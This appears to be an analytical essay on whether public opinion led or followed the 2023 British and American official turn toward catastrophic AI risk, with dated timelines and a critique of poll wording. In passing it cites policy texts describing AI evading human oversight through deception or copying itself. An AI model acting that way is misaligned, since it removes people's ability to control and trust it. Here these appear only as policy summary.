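# Did Public Opinion Lead or Follow the 2023 Government Turn toward Catastrophic AI Risk?

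## The 2023 turn and four accounts of the public's part in it

In 2023 the British and American governments began to speak officially of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass harm through misuse or loss of control. Its most extreme form, a threat to humanity's survival, is called existential risk. Officials had rarely mentioned either before. The "2023 turn" refers to this change in official language and some first steps to act on it. It came as pollsters were recording more worry about AI among the public. Worried voters may have pushed their governments, politicians and experts may have alarmed the public, or everyone may have been reacting to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022.

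### What governments said before and after

Officials knew of the idea of catastrophic AI risk before 2023. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, described a scenario in which super-intelligent machines could take away people's control over their future or even drive them to extinction, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The council expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be decades away, and thought the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

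Britain took a similar approach. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower" with the most pro-innovation regulation in the world. It gave catastrophic risk a much lower priority than growth. Near the end of its sixty-odd pages, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, roughly a system whose goals differ from those of the people it serves. The last of its ten actions on governance was to work out how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

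Other governments had similar priorities. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* traced the rush of national plans to a belief that economic development, military control and strategic competitiveness all depended on dominance in AI. Governments also talked about ethics. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, backed a partnership for "responsible and human-centric" AI at its 2021 and 2022 summits, according to the law and security site Lawfare. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, sorted 1,477 tweets about AI that members of the US Congress posted between 2017 and 2019. The share touching on ethics (bias, transparency, rights and so on) rose from almost nothing to about half, and the share on competition with China rose from nothing to about a quarter. Schiff did not track catastrophe separately, and notes that "AI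 safety" became a more common framing only in later years.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI development. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October the Biden administration issued an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. In November Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, where twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes these events as a progression from expert alarm to new institutions, and cautions that greater concern among researchers and the public need not change policy.

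### Why the order matters

One explanation of the earlier neglect is that voters did not reward action on a remote catastrophe. On this view, politicians faced no electoral pressure, which is the expectation of gaining or losing votes over an issue.

The best-known evidence for this is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. The paper estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of damage, so politicians had far too little electoral incentive to prepare.

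The incentive may be weaker still for catastrophes that nobody has lived through. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls their neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons". His slides for an OECD conference, *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (Wiener, 2010), list the lack of near-term political rewards among the causes. People also judge a danger partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and these catastrophes have none. Nor does people's concern keep pace with the number of possible deaths. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) concludes that the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar, vivid risks, but that experts should worry more than the public about rare, extreme ones.

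Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) question the premise about voters. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they report two large national surveys in which most Americans supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and favoured candidates who pursued it. They suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention spending, which would explain why it wins no votes. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. These findings only partly weaken the weak-pressure explanation, because electoral pressure depends on what politicians expect voters to do, and legislators who underestimate support for prevention feel no pressure to provide it. Gilens and colleagues asked about weather and disease, which people know from experience, so their result may not carry over to AI.

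The explanation also contains two claims that people often confuse. The enabling claim is that weak electoral pressure allowed governments to neglect catastrophic AI risk. The necessity claim is that the neglect could end only when pressure grew. The necessity claim does not follow from the enabling claim, because governments can also act for other reasons. Similarly, a student who faces no exam may still read a book on a friend's recommendation.

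Work from the London think tank Chatham House comes close to the necessity claim. It argues that durable international governance of AI may emerge only from a crisis, once the political costs of inaction, which need not mean votes, clearly exceed the costs of coordination. By contrast, the forum essay *Warning shots* argues that AI threatens politicians themselves, who could therefore act without any public outcry, much as governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before the first detonation. The comparison is imperfect, since those governments were fighting a world war. A third possibility is that policymakers neglect the risk out of ignorance. Another forum essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that most of the world's top policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This estimate is a guess, but if it is near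 the truth, a good briefing could end the neglect without changing any votes.

The order of events in 2023 therefore matters. If governments turned before electoral pressure rose, the necessity claim is wrong, at least for official statements and first steps. The enabling claim would be unaffected, because it concerns only the years of neglect.

### Concern, salience and pressure

Much of the confusion about public opinion and AI comes from treating worried poll answers as demands for action. Prompted concern is the share of people who say they are worried once a pollster names the danger. In one 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Some of them may have been thinking about it for months, and others may have first heard the idea in the poll question.

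Salience is how much people think about an issue without prompting and how high they rank it among other issues. It can be low even when prompted concern is high. In YouGov (2023), 17% of Britons first thought of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% first thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

Rankings need some care. Pollsters usually ask for the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers blend two quantities. One is importance, the weight *b* that a voter gives an issue when judging politicians. The other is the size of the problem, which is the distance between what the voter wants, *S*, and what the government delivers, *Q*. In its simplest form, an issue's standing as an important problem is

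*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the respondent names whichever issue has the largest product. AI can therefore come near the bottom because people do not care about it, because they think the government has it in hand, or because inflation is worse. A low ranking is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks.

Electoral pressure requires people to do more than hold an opinion. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that people engage more with issues they consider personally important, and politicians can see that engagement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from American disputes over AI data centres, where some town hall meetings had to move outdoors to fit everyone in. The post argues that no protest about AI safety has drawn a comparable turnout. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025)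 likewise judges that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. A politician can estimate the votes at stake from a crowd at a meeting, but mostly cannot from a poll in which 43% of people say they are somewhat concerned.

Permissive opinion lies between pressure and indifference. It makes an action safe for a government without demanding it. An AI example would be a voter who approves of a safety institute when asked but doesn't think about it afterwards. The idea comes from the study of European integration. For decades governments built common institutions without asking their voters, and could count on "a basic level of unexpressed support", as a writer at openDemocracy put it. That ended when integration became an issue in elections and referendums. *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (Hooghe and Marks, 2009) argues that the preferences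 of the public and the parties then became decisive.

The other two terms, elite cue and common shock, concern where opinions come from. An elite cue is a signal from politicians, experts or executives that shapes the public's view, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement. Cues usually reach people through the news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces by prominent Swedes, draws on earlier research in which politicians and leading media influence each other. A common shock is an event that moves the public and governments separately. For example, a bank failure can lead savers to withdraw their money and regulators to review their rules without either group consulting the other. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for a common shock in the 2023 turn.

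### Four accounts

The voters-led account is the textbook story of democracy. People become alarmed, representatives notice, and policy follows.

In the leaders-first account, alarm starts with elites and spreads to the public through elite cues. Some critics of the industry offer a variant in which company executives supplied the alarm. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* says that older industries answered accusations of harm by calling for more research, and accuses AI executives of turning attention to potential threats instead. The same dates could also fit a version in which experts sincerely warned everyone, so dates alone cannot show which version is right.

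In the common-shock account, one event moved both the public and governments, without either having to influence the other. Lawfare credits ChatGPT's release with fuelling work on AI governance during Japan's 2023 G7 presidency. The same release made a chatbot available to millions of voters.

The permissive account gives the public a smaller part. Governments had their own reasons to act, and opinion merely left the way clear.

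| Account | Timing | Salience | Reasons officials give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters led | Opinion shifts before the first official statements | High or climbing before governments act | Constituents, polls, the next election |
| Leaders moved first | Opinion shifts after experts, executives or ministers speak | Low at first, then rises with coverage of the warnings | Advice from experts and companies |
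| Common shock | Both shift soon after the same event, in no fixed order | Jumps after the event, even where leaders stay silent | The new systems and what they can do |
| Opinion permitted | No prior shift needed; people approve once asked | Low throughout | Expert or security advice, with the public as an audience to reassure |

The permissive-opinion account could be true together with either the leaders-first or the common-shock account, because it describes how hard the public pushed, while the other two describe who or what moved first. Only the voters-led account requires real electoral pressure before the turn.

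Officials' words can also be read in more than one way. After the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people would be concerned and that he wanted them "to be reassured". This seems to fit the permissive account, but a prime minister who had learned that voters were frightened would say much the same.

A government should expect to lose votes by turning back if public pressure caused its turn, but few or none if the public merely permitted it. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone observes that official interest has "waxed and waned dramatically", and mentions changes of government and competing priorities among the possible reasons. At the Paris summit in early 2025, the successor to Britain's, US vice president JD Vance announced "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". This loss of interest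 fits permission somewhat better than pressure, but it is weak evidence because public pressure can fade too.

### Why coming first does not prove causation

Even if the polls moved before the governments did, that would not show that voters led, because a common shock can produce the same pattern. People can try a new chatbot the week it appears, while a ministry needs months to draft a policy, so the public would seem to lead even if no official ever looked at a poll.

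Schiff's study shows how hard it is to rule out a common cause, even with good data. In weeks when the public tweeted one standard deviation more about AI, members of Congress posted about 22% more on the subject than usual. The reverse effect was about 2%. The public also led in a second model, which looked at influence from one week to the next. Yet Schiff warns that the week-by-week comparison leaves out "focusing events", the sudden developments that draw everyone's attention, and so cannot safely be read as causal. Schiff does think the lopsided result makes a hidden common cause less likely. The data end in 2019, though, three years before the largest focusing event in the field.

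The opposite error is also possible. Politicians try to guess where opinion is heading, so a minister who expects voters to be frightened by next spring may speak this autumn. The statement would then come before the voters' fear, even though the minister made it because he or she expected that fear.

The timing of polls also makes it hard to date changes in opinion. YouGov asked Britons about the most likely causes of human extinction in February 2022 and did not publish its next results on the question until 2023. ChatGPT's release and the call for a pause both came in between. The share naming AI rose by ten points between the two polls, but we can't tell from them in which month the rise happened.

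Timing is more useful for ruling out causes. If a government acted before opinion moved, the later movement cannot have caused the action, and a defender of the voters-led account has to show that officials expected it. That takes different evidence, such as private polling, campaign plans or testimony from people who took part in the decision.

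## Dating the official statements

Researchers comparing the 2023 government turn with the polls could date it from the first official mention of catastrophic AI risk, the first endorsement of the concern by a national leader, the first money or institution devoted to it, or the first legally binding act. In Britain, the first mention came by 2021, and the prime minister endorsed the concern in May or June 2023. The first money came in April, June or October 2023, depending on what counts as safety spending. Britain passed no binding act that year.

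### Choosing a marker

The date chosen for the government turn can determine the answer before anyone looks at polling data. An early date leaves little time for public opinion to have moved first, so leaders appear to have led, while a late date puts the turn after months of headlines and rising worry, so voters appear to have pushed for it.

First mentions are a poor way to date a government's turn because officials list many risks that they have no plans to act on. The US National Science and Technology Council described human extinction in 2016 and then set it aside, so dating by first mention would put the American turn six years before ChatGPT. Funding is a better sign of commitment, but a government can change its account of what the money is for, as Britain did. Binding acts show the most commitment, but they take so long to prepare that they may reflect what a government thought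 a year earlier.

A leader's endorsement suits the question best, because presidents and prime ministers can lose their own jobs in an election. But endorsements vary in strength. A leader may discuss a threat with visitors, report that experts fear it, or warn of it directly.

A workable rule is to count a statement as naming catastrophic risk if it mentions extinction, existential threats, the loss of human control over AI, or misuse that could kill on a large scale, such as using AI to help make biological weapons. Statements that mention only jobs, bias, privacy, disinformation or unspecified dangers to national security count as being about AI risk in general.

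The publication date of an official statement is only the latest date on which officials could have made the decision behind it. If public worry rose a few weeks before an announcement, officials may have settled the policy before that rise.

### Britain

The UK Government first mentioned catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT's release, in the AI strategy it published on 22 September 2021. The strategy included a passage on non-aligned AGI. Under it, the Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety. Ministers also promised that a white paper setting out planned policy would follow in early 2022.

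The UK government presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023) on 29 March 2023, more than a year late. It contains the phrase "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The phrase appears in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risk, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. In the same box, the government explains that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, mentioned physical harm, national security and mental health, but not existential risk. The government planned no new legislation at first, and wanted existing regulators to apply five non-binding principles. It updated the online text that August, but the correction slip lists only reworded consultation questions, so the phrase about existential risks was very probably there in March.

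On 24 April Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, justified the money mainly by growth and by "sovereign" national capability. It cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and promised pilots in public services within six months. It mentions safety repeatedly, but mostly as the reliability that would persuade businesses and the public to use the technology, and it doesn't mention catastrophe. Ministers had already announced the taskforce a month earlier, in a review of foreign and defence policy, so only the funding dates from April.

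The language changed on 24 May, when Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They issued a joint statement, which the government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). A single sentence in the fifth of its seven short paragraphs records that the prime minister and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed voluntary safety measures the companies were considering and possible routes to international cooperation.

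Most of the statement is about other things. Sunak called AI the defining technology of the time and argued that it needed guardrails so that the public could trust it. He presented Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion. The companies agreed to work with the new taskforce, which would now "advance approaches to AI safety" as well as help public services. The last paragraph promises that AI will improve life dramatically.

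The statement is a weak endorsement. It does not address how likely an existential threat is or how one might come about, and it commits nobody to anything firmer than cooperation. The government also wrote it jointly with three companies, so the wording may not have been Sunak's. Even so, in eight weeks the phrase had moved from a box in a long policy paper to a one-page statement in the prime minister's name.

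By early June, Sunak was using the word "existential" himself. In a television interview in Washington, reported in LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he said that AI "poses risks, not just existential", but also from misuse. He noted that AI's creators had compared the danger to nuclear war and pandemics, and added that he did not want to scare people. That week, Matt Clifford, his adviser on the taskforce, warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", while the junior technology minister, Paul Scully, told a conference not to focus only on a "Terminator-style scenario".

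Sunak (2023) went further on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech*. Most of the speech was a pitch to investors, but he told them that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He said that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that year, and that the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also cited the taskforce's £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. Seven weeks earlier, the government had presented the same £100 million as funding for infrastructure, public services and national capability. A researcher who dates the turn by funding must therefore choose between the day the government committed the money and the day it began to call it safety funding.

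Ministers renamed the taskforce to match its purpose. They told the UK Parliament that it became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most capable models.

The fullest official account of the danger came on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He read out the extinction statement, but told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that some experts think it will never happen. The same day, the government published its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, though he made it "a point of principle" not to rush to regulate. Under a strict reading of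 the institution marker, 26 October is the British date, because examining extreme risks was part of the institute's job from the start.

The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November, but its central message was already in a draft communiqué of 16 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that the draft warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and described systems that might seek more influence for themselves and reduce human control. The final declaration kept the warning of catastrophe. AISI's one-line summary in *First AI Safety Summit* leaves it out and mentions only agreement on the significance of advanced AI risks and the importance of testing, so summaries are a bad basis for dating such warnings.

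The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the outside events that could have caused a turn in 2023. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the EU wanted, before the Bletchley summit, any common approach to fit that legislation and to cover the loss of control over advanced systems.

Britain still had no binding rules when the summit ended. The government's February 2024 announcement, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, only made the case for future requirements on the most advanced systems.

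### The United States

American officials spent most of 2023 talking about AI risk in general. On 4 April, Biden opened a meeting with his science advisers by speaking of risks to society, the economy and national security (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*, Biden, 2023). He then turned to privacy, bias and disinformation, and compared AI with social media and its effect on young people. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

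A month later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) readout, published that day, lists risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values". *White House tells tech CEOs they have 'moral duty' on AI*, in The Ghana Report, says Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He did not specify the danger in the remarks it quoted.

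The British meeting took place less than three weeks later with largely the same companies. Both governments called for safeguards and listed national security among the risks, but only the British government used the word "existential" in its published record. The companies' beliefs are unlikely to have changed in that time, so the difference may come from what each government asked about or was willing to publish.

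Congress came closer on 16 May, though almost by accident. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of a subcommittee hearing, shows that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened with disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and called the loss of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare. He later quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

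Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that the senators should find out what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. The hearing record therefore contains a reference to human extinction, but it came from a company executive, and the senator who quoted it took it as a point about employment. A keyword search would count this as an official mention of existential risk, but anyone who reads the exchange would hesitate to do so. A hearing is also an act of the legislature, and senators speak for themselves.

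On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes Biden on the need to be "clear eyed and vigilant" about the threats from emerging technologies, which is again general, but the commitments were more specific. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies to Manage AI Risks* (EPIC, 2023) summarises them as covering security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and cybersecurity. The detailed text asked companies to test for biological, chemical and radiological dangers, and for models that could copy themselves. That text meets the rule for catastrophic risk, but a voter who saw only the president's announcement would not have heard about these tests.

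The executive order of 30 October follows the same pattern. Its opening section, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and national security. The catastrophic dangers are in a definition. The order applies special rules to "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of how they might do so:

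- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) called all three "somewhat speculative", although he thought existing models already showed early signs of them.

The order told the commerce secretary to make developers of such models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the secretary set a technical threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The secretary had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. Even the binding-act marker therefore has two American dates, that of the president's signature and the deadline for imposing the duty on companies. President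 Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

No American leader plainly stated the catastrophic risk from AI until 1 November, when Harris spoke in London the day before she appeared at Bletchley. She acknowledged that AI-made biological weapons and large cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence, then argued that everyday harms should be called "existential" too. She also announced an American AI safety institute.

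### The outside events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Both releases came before the white paper and all the later British and American statements of 2023, so the dates do not rule out either release as a cause.

The pause letter is dated 22 March but reached the press about a week later, on almost the same day as the white paper. VentureBeat's *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI* puts it "nearly a week" before Biden's remarks of 4 April. A government cannot draft and clear a long policy paper in a few days, so the letter was not the reason the white paper mentions existential risk. That mention is better explained as a continuation of the 2021 strategy.

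On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The White House meeting came three days later, probably too soon for his departure to have prompted it. The British joint statement came three weeks later, so his departure could have influenced it.

The extinction statement of 30 May cannot have caused the British joint statement, which came six days earlier. But the three executives who met Sunak all signed the extinction statement, and they may have given him the same warning privately before they gave it to the public. Sunak repeated the statement's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics on 7 June and quoted the whole statement in October. It clearly influenced his wording by then, but whether it also influenced his policy is less clear.

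### Dates to set against the polls

Judged by its leader's endorsement, Britain's turn can be dated to 24 May, when Sunak's office published the phrase, or, by a stricter standard, to 7 June, when he used it himself. The extinction statement and its heavy news coverage came between those dates. A rise in public worry during those two weeks would come after the turn if the first date is used and before it if the second is used, so any conclusion that relies on such a rise would depend on the choice of date.

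The best dates for the United States are 30 October, the date of the executive order, and 1 November, the date of Harris's speech. These dates test the claim that voters led the government less strictly than the British dates do, because the American public had five more months to become alarmed. The claim could therefore be wrong about Britain, where the leader spoke early, and still be right about America.

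| Date | Place | Event | Catastrophic risk named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | US | Science council report | Yes, then set aside |
| 22 September 2021 | Britain | National AI strategy | Yes, briefly |
| 30 November 2022 | Outside | ChatGPT released | – |
| 14 March 2023 | Outside | GPT-4 released | – |
| 22–29 March | Outside | Pause letter dated, then reported | Yes |
| 29 March | Britain | White paper on regulation | Yes, in one box |
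| 4 April | US | Biden's remarks to science advisers | No, general |
| 24 April | Britain | £100 million for taskforce | No, general |
| 1 May | Outside | Hinton's departure from Google reported | Yes |
| 4 May | US | White House meeting with executives | No, general |
| 16 May | US | Senate hearing | Quoted, then taken to mean jobs |
| 24 May | Britain | Joint statement with three executives | Yes, "existential threats" |
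| 30 May | Outside | Extinction statement | Yes |
| 7 June | Britain | Sunak's Washington interview | Yes, in his own words |
| 12 June | Britain | London Tech Week speech | Yes, citing AI's pioneers |
| 21 July | US | Voluntary commitments | In the detailed text only |
| 7 September | Britain | Taskforce renamed | – |
| 26 October | Britain | Speech announcing AI Safety Institute | Yes, including loss of control |
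| 30 October | US | Executive order | Yes, in a definition |
| 1 November | US | Harris's London speech | Yes |
| 1–2 November | Britain | Bletchley summit and declaration | Yes |

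## Reading the 2023 polls

Pollsters who asked about AI catastrophe in 2023 published figures from 19% to 86%. In Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), 19% of British adults thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about that outcome. Ipsos (2023), in a poll for Reuters, found that 61% of Americans agreed AI might put humanity's future at risk. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a press release from a think tank that campaigns for caution, reported that 86% of American voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

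All four figures can be accurate, because people were answering different questions. Most of the gap comes from the wording and from which answers the pollsters added together. Differences in who took part seem to matter much less.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2023 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers added together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first | 3 April | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | Very, somewhat | 46% |
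| YouGov, second | 7–11 April | 1,000 US citizens | The same | Very, somewhat | 46% |
| Ipsos for Reuters | 9–15 May | 4,415 US adults | Agreement that AI may risk humankind's future | Strongly, somewhat | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July | 1,001 US voters | Concern about a threat to the human race | Extremely, very, somewhat | 76% |
| AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July | 1,001 US voters | Likelihood that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe | Extremely, very, somewhat | 86% |
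| Ipsos in Britain | 14–20 September | 5,098 UK adults | Likelihood that AI will lead to human extinction | Likely | 19% |

### Who took part

Ipsos used a probability panel for its British poll. The company picks home addresses at random and invites the people who live there to join, so every household has a known chance of selection. It lends tablets and provides free data to those without internet access. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) used an American panel of the same kind.

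YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members signed themselves up. To make 1,000 of them resemble the country, YouGov drew a random sample of Americans from a 2019 census survey and looked for panel members who matched them. It then weighted the answers, counting some people slightly more than others, to get the right mix of ages, education levels, past votes and party loyalties. YouGov also ran the AI Policy Institute's online poll and weighted it by gender, age, race, education and region, according to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023).

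Weighting corrects only for the traits a pollster includes. A pollster asking about AI could easily leave out how much people use it. In YouGov's second poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. People who volunteer for online surveys may well use chatbots more than other people of the same age and education, which would raise the overall share who said they were concerned.

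The effect would be small, though. If frequent users made up ten points more of the sample than of the country, and people who never use AI ten points less, the total would be 2.6 points too high. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes a Monmouth University telephone poll from January 2023 in which 55% were worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. YouGov's figure was lower, so its opt-in panel did not obviously overstate concern.

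The margin of error that pollsters publish is a separate matter. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When half the sample gives an answer, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 0.7 for 20,810. This margin covers only random sampling error. If a panel doesn't represent the public, or a question leads people towards an answer, a larger sample won't correct the bias.

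### Question order

YouGov's first poll came days after the pause letter and had three questions. YouGov first asked about the chance that AI would overtake human intelligence. It then described the letter, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether people supported a pause. Last, it asked how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all, with 13% unsure.

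Critics in the press and on social media objected to the poll's design. People who have just read that a thousand technology leaders fear profound risks may give a more worried answer to the next question than they otherwise would. Respondents also had no way to say that AI couldn't end humanity.

In response to the criticism, YouGov ran the poll again a few days later with a different design. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after those on extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity in general, then about how likely AI was to cause it. It then asked how concerned people were, leaving out the 10% who had called this impossible. YouGov also added eight other possible causes of extinction. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for the same total of 46%.

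The second poll is good evidence that the pause letter's language did not produce the 46%. It is weaker evidence that question order makes no difference, because YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the letter may have lowered concern while the new opening questions about the end of humanity raised it.

YouGov's results suggest that naming a threat raises the concern people report. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending. Once it named nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned about those ending it. So at least 23% of the sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but had not just said they were concerned about it ending. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains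 it. Naming AI probably had some of the same effect, which is a reason to treat all prompted concern as an upper estimate of what people had on their minds beforehand.

The eight other threats are the most useful part of the second poll, because they give the 46% something to stand next to:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
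| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. Some of them surely meant it, but one in ten respondents expressed concern about all nine threats, which suggests that part of each total comes from people who say yes to any threat listed. Concern about AI, at 46%, was well above both figures but twenty points below concern about nuclear weapons and world war.

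AI's rank of fifth out of nine depends on the other eight items. Without aliens and asteroids on the list, AI would have ranked near the bottom. The polling company Public First used roughly such a list in March 2023, asking about seven dangers for the next fifty years. According to AI Impacts, AI ranked sixth for worry, although 56% were worried about it, and last for the risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilisation.

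### The wording test on a pause

Critics had also complained that the pause question cited only one side. So in the second poll, YouGov randomly split its sample into three groups and gave each a different version of the question. Because the assignment was random, any real difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
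| The letter's warning only (the original wording) | 61% | 19% |
| The letter's warning and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov reasonably concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried. But each group had only about 330 people, so two results would need to differ by about seven or eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test could have detected a large effect, but it would probably have missed a four-point difference.

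Support for a pause, measured with the original wording, fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, a week or so later. That difference was larger than the differences among the three wordings within one poll. The letter may have been fading from the news, the question's new position may have mattered, or people who had just rated nuclear war and pandemics may have found a pause in AI research less pressing. It is impossible to tell from the two polls which of these explains the fall. A similar change later in the year would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that the public was responding to a minister's speech.

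### Agreeing with a statement

In May, Ipsos asked 4,415 adults for Reuters how far they agreed with statements about AI. One began "The uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI) could be so harmful" and ended "that it may risk the future of humankind". In response, 26% agreed strongly and 35% somewhat, a total of 61%. Another 22% disagreed and 17% did not know.

This is an easy statement to agree with. It contains both "could" and "may", so a person who puts the danger at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. It also presupposes that AI has uncontrollable effects. Only 52% agreed with another statement in the same set, that AI "is bad for humanity". At least some people therefore accepted that AI might put humanity's future at risk without agreeing that it is bad for humanity.

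The possibility sounded more certain by the time it reached readers. Reuters dropped both hedges in its headline, *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans*, but kept one in the story, which reported that 61% "believe it could threaten civilisation".

Survey researchers also worry about agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It can be strong when people know little about the subject and have no settled view. Ipsos put the statement third in a run of four, all critical of AI, so anyone who agreed out of habit would have counted as worried on every one.

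One way to measure the bias is to reverse a question. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other possible minds, found that 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that when the institute asked about opposition instead, 37% said they opposed such regulation. If everyone had answered consistently, no more than 29% could have opposed it, so at least eight points came from something other than people's views on regulation. A bias of that size would still leave the Reuters/Ipsos figure just above half.

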